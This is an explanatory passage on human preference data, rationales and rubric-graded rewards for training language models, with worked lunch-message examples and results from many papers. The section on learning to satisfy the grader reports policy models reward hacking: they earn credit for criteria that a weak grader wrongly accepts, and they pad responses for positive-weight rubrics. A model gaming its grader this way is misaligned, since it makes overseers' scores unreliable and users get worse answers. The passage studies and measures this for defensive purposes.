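This is only a weak argument against pairing the best response with the worst in a human ranking. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring of five random responses was a good substitute for their ideal loser, and human rankings usually contain about five responses. The poor results for close pairs may also be partly due to the reward model, which could easily put two similar responses in the wrong order. A careful annotator's judgement of C against B may be more useful than the reward model's.

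The purpose of the training matters too. A policy model may improve quickly by learning to avoid responses like D, but a reward model trained only on pairs that include such responses may fail to distinguish between two good ones. Its errors among the best responses matter most in later training.

What a model learns from a pair also depends on where the responses came from. *DCRM* (2025) separates datasets whose paired responses come from the same model and those whose paired responses come from different models. Some datasets that pair different models always label the stronger model's response as the winner. If the stronger model had written B and the weaker one C, such a dataset would label this pair incorrectly. A policy model could also learn to imitate the stronger model's habits, whether or not they make a response better.

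### Ties and preference strength

HelpSteer3 annotators can't choose a tie, but one can arise when the team rounds the average of the three closest verdicts to a whole number. If one annotator slightly prefers Response 1 (−1) and two slightly prefer Response 2 (1 and 1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, so a weak two-to-one majority is recorded as a tie. The released dataset includes these ties, but the team did not use them to train reward models.

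With pairs, an engineer can simply leave out ties. In a longer ranking, the engineer can leave a tie unresolved and keep the rest of the order. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* does this by adding up the probabilities of all the full orders that fit a partial one. If the annotator couldn't decide between B and D, the orders A, C, B, D (probability 0.29) and A, C, D, B (probability 0.06) would both fit. Training would raise their total probability of 0.35 without favouring either order.

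Preference strength needs a change to the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared three versions for HelpSteer2-Preference, where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The regular loss ignores strength. The margin loss, from Touvron and colleagues (2023), demands a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss gives a strong preference more weight, as if the pair appeared two or three times in the data, but doesn't require a gap of any particular size. For the three neighbouring pairs in the lunch ranking, the losses are:

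| Pair | Strength | Score gap | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| B over D | 1 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The scaled loss scored highest on RewardBench both when the team trained on preferences alone (92.7) and when it trained on helpfulness scores first (93.7). The regular and margin losses both scored 91.5 with preferences alone, and 92.7 and 93.0 respectively with helpfulness scores first. These differences are small and come from a single dataset and test. The team used the scaled loss again for HelpSteer3.

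In a stack ranking, the annotator records the strength of the preference for A over C and for C over B, but not for A over B. Adding the two strengths would give 4, which is off the scale. The engineer has to ask for the missing strengths, estimate them from separate scores, or use strength only for neighbouring pairs.

### What an order leaves out

An order doesn't record the reason for a preference. The annotator ranked C above B because B got the share wrong, but C is also longer, shows its working and doesn't thank the team for their company. The label fits any of these explanations. In four of the six lunch pairs, the winner is the longer response, so a reward model that scored responses only by length would get two-thirds of the labels right.

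Wang and colleagues tested their English reward model on pairs in which one response contains a deliberate error. When both responses were short, the model rated the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the response with the error was long, this fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on the other languages in HelpSteer3, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias toward longer responses depends on the training data. More varied pairs can separate length from correctness, and some developers also train on the written reasons.

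An order also doesn't show whether the best response is good enough. Subtracting 10 from all four lunch scores leaves every gap the same, so the loss and the probability of the order don't change. To give the scores a reference point across the whole dataset, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0. This still doesn't show whether the top-ranked response to a particular prompt is usable.

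A ranking doesn't record how good each response is, and this can affect the trained model. *AIR* (2025) compared DPO training on pairs with similar score gaps but different overall quality, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Models trained on pairs with a high-scoring winner scored 9.35 points higher overall than those trained on pairs with a low-scoring one. To select the better pairs, an engineer needs a separate score for each response as well as the order.

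## How rationales become training data

A standard reward model learns from the prompt, the responses and the label. In the worked example, the loss for ranking C over B was 0.47, and it would be the same with a strong rationale, a weak one or none. Wang and colleagues trained the standard HelpSteer3 reward models this way, on the averaged verdicts without the written justifications. A rationale can still help a reviewer, but it affects a model only if the training method uses the text.

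### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most methods that use the text train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of the responses before giving a verdict. Developers often train these models, too, on the verdict alone, with a reward of 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. A model that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, and when it is right, training reinforces whatever critique it wrote before guessing. For responses C and B, a model could earn the full reward by writing "C is more detailed" and choosing C.

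*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. It compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3 and counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. Among correct verdicts, 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% of those from a reward model with 7 billion parameters came with a flawed critique. On mathematics problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid working, because there are too many possible answers for guessing to succeed often.

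A reward model that gives wrong reasons for its verdicts can damage the policy model trained with it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When each was used to train the same policy model, the rewards rose steadily in both runs, but test results kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

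Lai and colleagues also looked for this pattern across several reward models. The share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons correlated at 0.947 with the policy models' results, while plain accuracy correlated at only 0.366. The difference is large, but they tested few reward models, and most were variants of the same two Qwen models.

### Splitting human rationales into atomic reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how well a model's reasons match people's. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, took 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and used GPT-5 to split the annotators' rationales into individual reasons.

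GPT-5 was instructed to keep specific faults, merge duplicates, and discard anything vague, subjective, neutral or contradictory. It could use the annotators' longer comments to make a vague point concrete, but it couldn't add faults of its own. In one example, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. The first response suggests that the minister Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized". GPT-5 kept the annotators' point that no source supports this, but discarded one annotator's statement that the second response was "less subjective".

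The researchers kept only examples with three to seven reasons, because they found that lists outside this range often came from poor feedback. They also read 93 random examples and judged the atomic reasons faithful to the originals.

For C and B, the human list could be:

1. B's message gives the share as £9.00 instead of £9.35.
2. C is eight words over the limit.
3. C's phrase "pay up" may annoy colleagues.

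The list includes faults in the winner as well as the loser. The model under test then writes its own list, with the most important reason first, and a second model scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A vague reason scores 0 even if it is about the right topic. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the model recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}, \qquad S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

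where

- $N$ is the number of examples, and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons in example $k$
- $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with model reason $j$
- $\pi$ is a set of matches in which each reason appears at most once
- $S$ is the highest total score that any such set gives.

Suppose a model writes "B's share should be £9.35" and "C has 68 words and tells colleagues to pay up". The second sentence covers two human reasons but can match only one, so the model scores 2/3. This rule prevents a model from getting a high score with one broad sentence. In the tests, every model also had to give the same number of reasons, such as five, so that no model could gain by listing more.

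### The advertisement case

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, though newer models may do better. Some models with similar accuracy differed widely in rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the right response about as often as the larger o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one case, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", followed by "count limit 100". The annotators preferred response B for these reasons:

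| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | found | missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A is over 100 characters | found | missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |

Both models chose B. But o3-mini praised B for its emojis, its clear separation of the ads and its "Under 100 Characters" label, which the model accepted without counting the characters.

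The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually has a more serious meaning in AI safety, where it describes a model that behaves well during training to hide that it has different goals. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

### Are the human reasons right?

Rationale consistency measures agreement with people, and people can be wrong. The advertisement case is an example. The user didn't say whether the limit of 100 was in characters or words. Response A's four ads total about 65 words, so A is within the limit if the user meant words. The objection to hashtags is a matter of taste. A model that questioned either reason might have judged more carefully than one that repeated both.

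Annotators also miss faults. If they all overlooked B's wrong share, the human list for C and B would contain only C's length and tone. A model could then get full marks without noticing the wrong share, and would get no credit for noticing it. Even careful annotators leave out true reasons when they have only 50 words. Knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator recovers would make a model's score easier to interpret. If people recovered only half, a score of 0.4 would be quite good.

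Wang, Liu and colleagues checked that their measure is stable. The scores were almost the same when a different model did the matching ($R^2$ = 0.983). The ranking of the models also stayed similar on 207 creative writing examples from other annotators, with a correlation of 0.85. However, a measure can be stable and still reward mistakes that the annotators share.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same verdict. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their check, which suggests that good preference data has fairly objective reasons behind it. However, Gemini 3 Pro did the checking and also produced the reference rationales, either by writing them or by merging human ones, so the strong models may have passed partly because they reason like Gemini.

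### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

A better argument for using human reasons is that training on them can improve a model's verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues score the model's list of reasons by average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

Here $I(k)$ is 1 if the model's reason in place $k$ matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. For the three human reasons about C and B, two possible lists would score:

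| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | match (1/1) | no match | match (2/3) | (1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.56 |
| Second list | no match | match (1/2) | match (2/3) | (0.5 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.39 |

Both lists recover two of the three human reasons, but the first scores higher because it starts with a match. The final reward is

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

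where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. If both lists end with the right verdict, their rewards are 0.56 and 0.39. The training method samples several judgements of the same pair and reinforces the ones that score above average, so it would favour the first list over the second. With a reward for the verdict alone, both would get 1 and training would treat them the same.

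Average precision has a weakness here because it gives all human reasons equal weight, even though the share is the fault that decides the ranking. A model's list that put C's length and tone in the first two places and omitted the share would score (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. That is higher than the score of the first list in the table, even if that list starts with the share.

The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them. With both parts of the reward, it was more accurate than with the verdict alone on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle differences and style bias, and on JudgeBench, which tests difficult knowledge and reasoning:

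| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 examples rose from 25% before training to 37% after training with the combined reward, but fell to 21% when only the verdict was rewarded. The verdict-only model had learned to skip the comparison, and the share of its reasons in which it praised one response without mentioning the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero.

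The gain was much smaller on creative writing, which the training data didn't cover in the same way. Consistency rose by 1.4 percentage points with the combined reward but fell by 7.1 points with the verdict alone. Even so, a policy model trained with the combined-reward model scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of the Arena Hard v2 test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only model. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

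*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found no such advantage when it trained two smaller models with a rationale-consistency reward. The first model averaged 65.9% accuracy over seven tests with either this reward or a verdict-only reward. The second averaged 66.6% with the rationale-consistency reward and 67.4% with the verdict-only reward. But the rationale-consistency method needs human rationales, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples, while the verdict-only method used them all. A verdict-only run on the same 12,000 examples would show how much the reasons contributed.

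### Making a few human critiques go further

Most preference data has no written reasons, so researchers have looked for ways to get more use out of a small number of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues first tested whether a model could recognise a sound critique without human help. They labelled 49 critiques by hand and asked GPT-5 mini to judge them. It was right 49% of the time on its own, 78% when it compared all the points in each critique with those in the human-written one, and 86% when it compared only the core points and ignored minor complaints. The sample is small, but the human-written critiques clearly made the task easier.

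They then added a bonus to the reward when the reward model gave the right verdict and the core points of its critique were close enough to the human ones. For data without human critiques, a second model learned to predict the bonus. It had to keep learning throughout training because its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, and rewarding just the verdict elsewhere, worked worse than rewarding just the verdict everywhere. Adding rationales may therefore not help a project that has them for only some of its data.

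On seven tests, the full method averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The critiques were also more specific than those of a model trained only on verdicts, with "incorrect" and "unusable" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

EnGRICH keeps more of the detail in human critiques. Its rubric writer learns from the human critiques which key points a good critique of a given pair should cover, and then writes such points for pairs that have no human critique. A checker marks each point as a match, missing or incorrect, and the score is

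$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matching, missing and incorrect points. Suppose a critique of C and B gets the share right but leaves out C's length and tone. It has one match and two missing points, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it also claimed that C was within the word limit, one missing point would become incorrect and the score would fall to 2/5, or 0.4. A false statement therefore costs more than an omission.

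When every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, Li, Wang and colleagues also use the marks to show the model which points its critique missed or misstated. They then let it try again without revealing the right verdict. With human critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, the two models averaged 69.2% and 70.3%, about 3 percentage points above verdict-only training. Results improved as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000.

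Imitating the human critiques was less reliable. It raised one model's average from 63.1% to 65.2% but lowered the other's from 62.9% to 61.4%. Human critiques seem more useful as a standard for checking a model's reasoning than as text to copy.

### Adding rationales to direct preference optimization

An earlier approach used rationales to train the policy model directly. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a term to the DPO loss:

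$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The new term is smaller when the policy model $\pi_\theta$ gives a high probability to the rationale $r$, given the prompt and the two responses with their preference label. The number $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. For C and B, the model would learn both to make C more likely than B and to explain that B has the wrong share.

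Just and colleagues argue that a rationale helps most when the responses alone would suggest the wrong lesson, such as that C is better than B because it is longer. In their experiments, training with rationales required as little as a third of the preference data. With the same amount of data, adding rationales improved the win rate against the model before preference training by 8–9%. The resulting models were also less wordy and made fewer false statements than those trained with ordinary DPO.

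However, language models wrote these rationales, so the results don't show what human-written rationales would add. A model that has to explain a label will probably find a plausible reason even if the label is wrong, much as the participants in Wu's experiment defended responses they had rejected. An annotator who writes the reason from the evidence has a chance to notice the mistake.

### Feedback that someone else can apply

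Reasons can also help a model improve a response after writing it. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used annotators' comments on individual responses for this purpose. A separate group of people used the comments of the three annotators who agreed most to edit the response, then summarised their changes. The team left out responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because they needed no editing, or not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

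The team then trained one model to write feedback, using comments on 81,642 responses, and another to edit responses, using 14,461 responses with human edits. At first the edit model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, because copying most of the text was an easy way to resemble the human edits. The team corrected this with a reward model trained to prefer good edits over both unchanged copies and edits that ignored the feedback.

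When a user sends a prompt, one model drafts a response, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it. This raised one 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 87.0, a difference within the margin of error, and another's from 62.4 to 74.8. The system built on the first model reached 92.7 with eight drafts per prompt, more feedback on each draft and a better model to select the final response.

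The feedback mattered most for difficult prompts. Without reinforcement learning, the edit model scored 86.4 on Arena Hard with feedback and 84.5 without it, slightly below the score of the unedited drafts. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, it scored 64.4 with feedback and 67.4 without it.

Much of the feedback was of little use because it described a response's quality without suggesting improvements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that the edit model could act on only about two in ten comments. They got better results by generating more comments and choosing those with words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". For lunch response B, an editor could act on "the message should ask for £9.35, not £9.00". The comment "the message is friendly but only slightly helpful" contains "but", another of their keywords, yet doesn't show what to change.

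### What each method needs from the annotator

The methods differ in how much human writing they need and in what they do with it:

| Method | What it learns from | What the annotator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | The preference label, sometimes with its strength | Nothing |
| DPO with rationales | The label and one rationale per pair | Nothing, in the 2024 experiments |
| Rationale-consistency reward | The label and a list of separate faults | Specific faults for every training pair |
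| *R-Align* | The label and a reference rationale | Rationales for some pairs, while a model writes the rest |
| Core-point reward and *EnGRICH* | Labels for all pairs and critiques for some | The most important points for some pairs |
| Feedback and edit models | Comments on one response and an edited version | Specific faults, which a second person corrects |

The qualities that make a rationale easy to review, such as naming the deciding difference and its evidence, help all the methods that use human text. These methods also give annotators other reasons to word rationales carefully.

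Annotators should state faults explicitly. GPT-5's instructions for splitting rationales exclude neutral statements, so it might drop "C gives the correct amount" but would keep "B gives £9.00 instead of £9.35". Annotators should also describe the winner's faults, since the human list covers both responses, and state each fault separately so that a model can match it individually.

The annotator should also identify the deciding fault, because a list of atomic reasons doesn't show whether a wrong share or a rude phrase mattered more. A method that looks for core points can use a word such as "lesser" to distinguish major faults from minor ones. Adding trivial faults to make a rationale look thorough could do harm, because the rationale-consistency reward would teach the model to treat them as equal in importance to serious ones.

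The strong rationale for C over B in the HelpSteer3 format mentioned C's "length and tone" without describing either fault. A version better suited to these methods would be:

> Response C is better than Response B because B's message gives each share as £9.00 instead of £9.35, which leaves £4.20 unpaid. C is eight words over the limit, and "pay up" may annoy colleagues, but these faults are less serious.

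This takes 40 words, and a model can split it into the three atomic reasons without guessing what the annotator meant. The studies above used a model to split ordinary rationales, so they don't show whether asking annotators to write this way would produce a better reward model. A project could test this by having two groups of annotators explain the same rankings, one group in each style, and training a reward model on each set of explanations.

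## When a model applies the rubric

A person can mark four lunch responses in a few minutes, but training a policy model can require marks for hundreds of thousands of responses, which the model writes only as training goes along. One solution is for people to write the rubric and for a language model, called a model grader, to apply it. The policy model then learns directly from the marks, without a reward model trained on human rankings.

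### From marks to an updated model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic design. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy model writes several responses to a prompt (16 in their experiments).
2. The grader decides whether each response meets each criterion.
3. A formula, usually the weighted sum, combines the marks into one reward per response.
4. An update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

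For the last step they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy model had written the four lunch responses and the grader had marked them as the annotator did:

| Response | Score out of 16 | Reward | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1.00 | +1.24 |
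| C | 13 | 0.81 | +0.41 |
| B | 11 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| D | 6 | 0.38 | −1.51 |

Training makes C more likely even though it breaks the word limit, because it is better than the average of this group. Training would make C less likely in a group of better responses.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. With 16 responses per prompt, one pass through either set produces around 320,000 responses. Language models also wrote most of the rubrics, turning a reference answer for each prompt into 7 to 20 criteria.

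The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In one, the grader marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with ratings from a grader that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

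GPT-4o mini was the grader both during training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what this grader scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that test has an answer key.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, which a rubric can assess.

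### Why errors at the top do the most harm

No grader is always right, but some of its errors matter much more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the formula behind direct preference optimization, rearranged to give the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reward is in the exponent, so high-scoring responses quickly dominate. Suppose that the four lunch responses are the only possible ones, that the reference model writes each a quarter of the time, and that the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained policy would then write them this often:

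| | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 83% | 13% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Grader gives D 5 points too many | 81% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Grader gives B 5 points too many | 46% | 7% | 46% | 0.1% |

Both errors are worth 5 points. Overrating D hardly changes what users see, because D still scores far below A. But if the grader overlooks B's wrong share, B ties with A and almost half of all users get a message that asks for too little money.

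Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect more generally, assuming the quality of responses is evenly spread. When a grader reversed the order of the best responses, results looked acceptable at first but collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference model. When a grader ranked only the top 10% correctly, the policy still came close to the best possible result after moderate training.

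The proposed remedy is to refine the rubric by comparing very good responses. A model scores a pool of responses with the current rubric, takes the two with the highest scores, and looks for differences that the rubric misses. It adds criteria for these differences or sharpens existing ones, then repeats the process.

A response E to the lunch prompt might give the right total and add, "Hi all, could you please send me £9.35 each for lunch by Friday?" E would get 16 points, the same as A, even though the user never mentioned Friday. A new criterion, "sets no deadline that the user did not ask for", would score E below A.

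To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five versions of each rubric. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with other strong models added for the diverse set. The table has the trained model's win rates against a finished model of the same size:

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
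| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

On general and health prompts, training the model to imitate the great responses gave higher win rates (35.9% and 25.8%) than training it with the unrefined rubrics. Refining the rubrics delayed the point at which further training made the model worse, but did not eliminate it.

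GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers used one model for both so that a difference in taste between writer and judge couldn't affect the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. HealthBench is a more independent check because its criteria come from physicians. The score on it rose from 0.300 with the unrefined rubric to 0.351 with the best one.

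### Which responses people should rank

No people ranked responses in these experiments, so any advice for annotators is an inference. The most obvious inference is that annotators should see several strong responses, preferably from different models. A set with one good response and three poor ones mostly produces judgements that the good response beats a poor one, which add little once the policy model has stopped writing such poor responses. Comparing two strong responses is harder and more useful.

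Strong responses from other models may not help if the project records only their order. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 of these responses to 5,000 from the policy itself, a standard reward model didn't guide the policy any better. They suspect that standard reward models learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing. A criterion avoids this by specifying what matters, so the annotator's reason for ranking A above E may be more useful than the ranking.

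Xiao and colleagues got poor results with pairs from the top of the range, but a reward model, not a person, had labelled those pairs, so the results may not conflict with this advice. Annotators also find close pairs difficult, so a project that uses such pairs should allow more time or assign more annotators per task.

Poor responses are still useful because a policy model writes more of them early in training, and a rare dangerous response can matter out of proportion to its frequency.

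### Learning to satisfy the grader

A policy model can raise its marks by improving or by finding responses that the grader wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three stronger models marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its own grader, and calculated what share of them all three stronger models rejected:

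| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the apparent progress was false. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with that grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

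GPT-5.4 helped sort the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, which would look like this in the worked examples:

| Grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Email D gets credit for "gives the new date, time and room" without naming the room |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | A response with only the total gets credit for the share, because the team could divide by 12 |
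| Accepts something merely similar | 29.4% | "About £9 each" gets credit for £9.35 |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria and stating exact values should therefore help whichever grader a project uses.

Monitoring training with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no grader. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, whereas the training grader's scores kept rising until the end or very close to it.

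A better grader can't make up for a gap in the rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so the policy gained reward by mentioning more things and lost none directly for false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues support this explanation only with correlations, but it is a good reason to include negative criteria.

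Other researchers change how training uses the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes giving credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them, which keeps easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one. The hard rules in ReVeR are similar.

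### When graders disagree

The choice of grader affects the trained model even if the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five graders. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the grader. No grader gave the best results on everything. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave better results on emergency referrals, for example, and GPT-4o mini on expressing uncertainty.

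Some graders also encouraged very long responses. On a subset of prompts with a limit of about 4,000 characters, 97% of the responses from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B hit the limit, compared with 4% before training. The trained policy scored 0.208 on this subset, below the untrained model's 0.266. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, so a model that marks single criteria accurately can still encourage overly long responses, at least when it gives one overall rating, as it did here. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, a length penalty halved the average length and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314.

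Averaging two graders' ratings didn't solve these problems. Policies trained with ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.296 and 0.338, and a policy trained with the average of their ratings scored 0.307. Liu and colleagues therefore made two changes.

The first uses each grader's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5 before it gives one. The method calculates the average rating $E$ and the variance from these probabilities, and weights the grader by

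$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

If one grader puts all its probability on a 4, its weight is 1. If another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 3.67, instead of the plain average of 3.5.

The second change gives a response the average reward of its group if the graders' ratings are more than 1.2 points apart, so GRPO doesn't push the model toward or away from that response. Using both changes with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini gave a HealthBench score of 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single grader. Without the second change, the score was 0.330.

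The gain may be fragile. In tests on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with the other pair of graders, raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.4 points lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, even though the share of responses removed fell only from 5% to 2%. This suggests that chance plays a large part. On GPQA Diamond, the improvement from 0.406 to 0.412 was not statistically significant.

Removing disagreements has the same drawback for models as for people. If one grader flags dangerous medical advice and the other misses it, the method discards the correct warning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

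### When combining the marks changes the order

A grader can also give scores that show how sure it is that a response meets a criterion. This preserves more detail than a yes or no, but it can distort the order. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

where $D_k$ is the grader's score for criterion $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion with a large gain has more influence than one with a small gain, even if the rubric gives them equal weights.

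Suppose a grader scores politeness decisively, with a gain of 20, but arithmetic hesitantly, with a gain of 4 each for the total and the share. For simplicity, let every unmet criterion score 0. A blunt message with both figures right meets two of the three criteria but scores 8, so it loses to a polite message with both figures wrong, which scores 20.

In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, the scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it worked against it. Rescaling the scores to correct the imbalance, so that all gains were equal, lowered the share of groups with a completely correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to do it. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random errors in that criterion's scores.

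Their own method limits extreme scores instead. It splits all the scores for a group of responses into a low cluster and a high cluster, and uses the median of each cluster as a limit. If the limits in the lunch example were 0 and 5, the blunt message would still score 8 and the polite one would fall to 5.

With this method, the share of completely correct rankings rose in all four tests, by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points. A better grader helped more. With the same data and method, replacing a 7-billion-parameter grader with a newer 27-billion-parameter one raised the share from 75.3% to 84.9%. Training with limited scores raised a model's result on WritingBench, a writing test scored by another model, from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when the scores were unlimited.

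In the ranking tests, the "correct" order ranks responses by how many criteria they meet. For the lunch responses, this would put B above C, although C is better for the user. The tests therefore show that the method recovers the count-based order more reliably, but not that its order is closer to what people would prefer. They also don't show whether official importance weights are useful. Those weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, but accuracy was measured against an order that ignored importance.

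### Rubrics that mislead the grader

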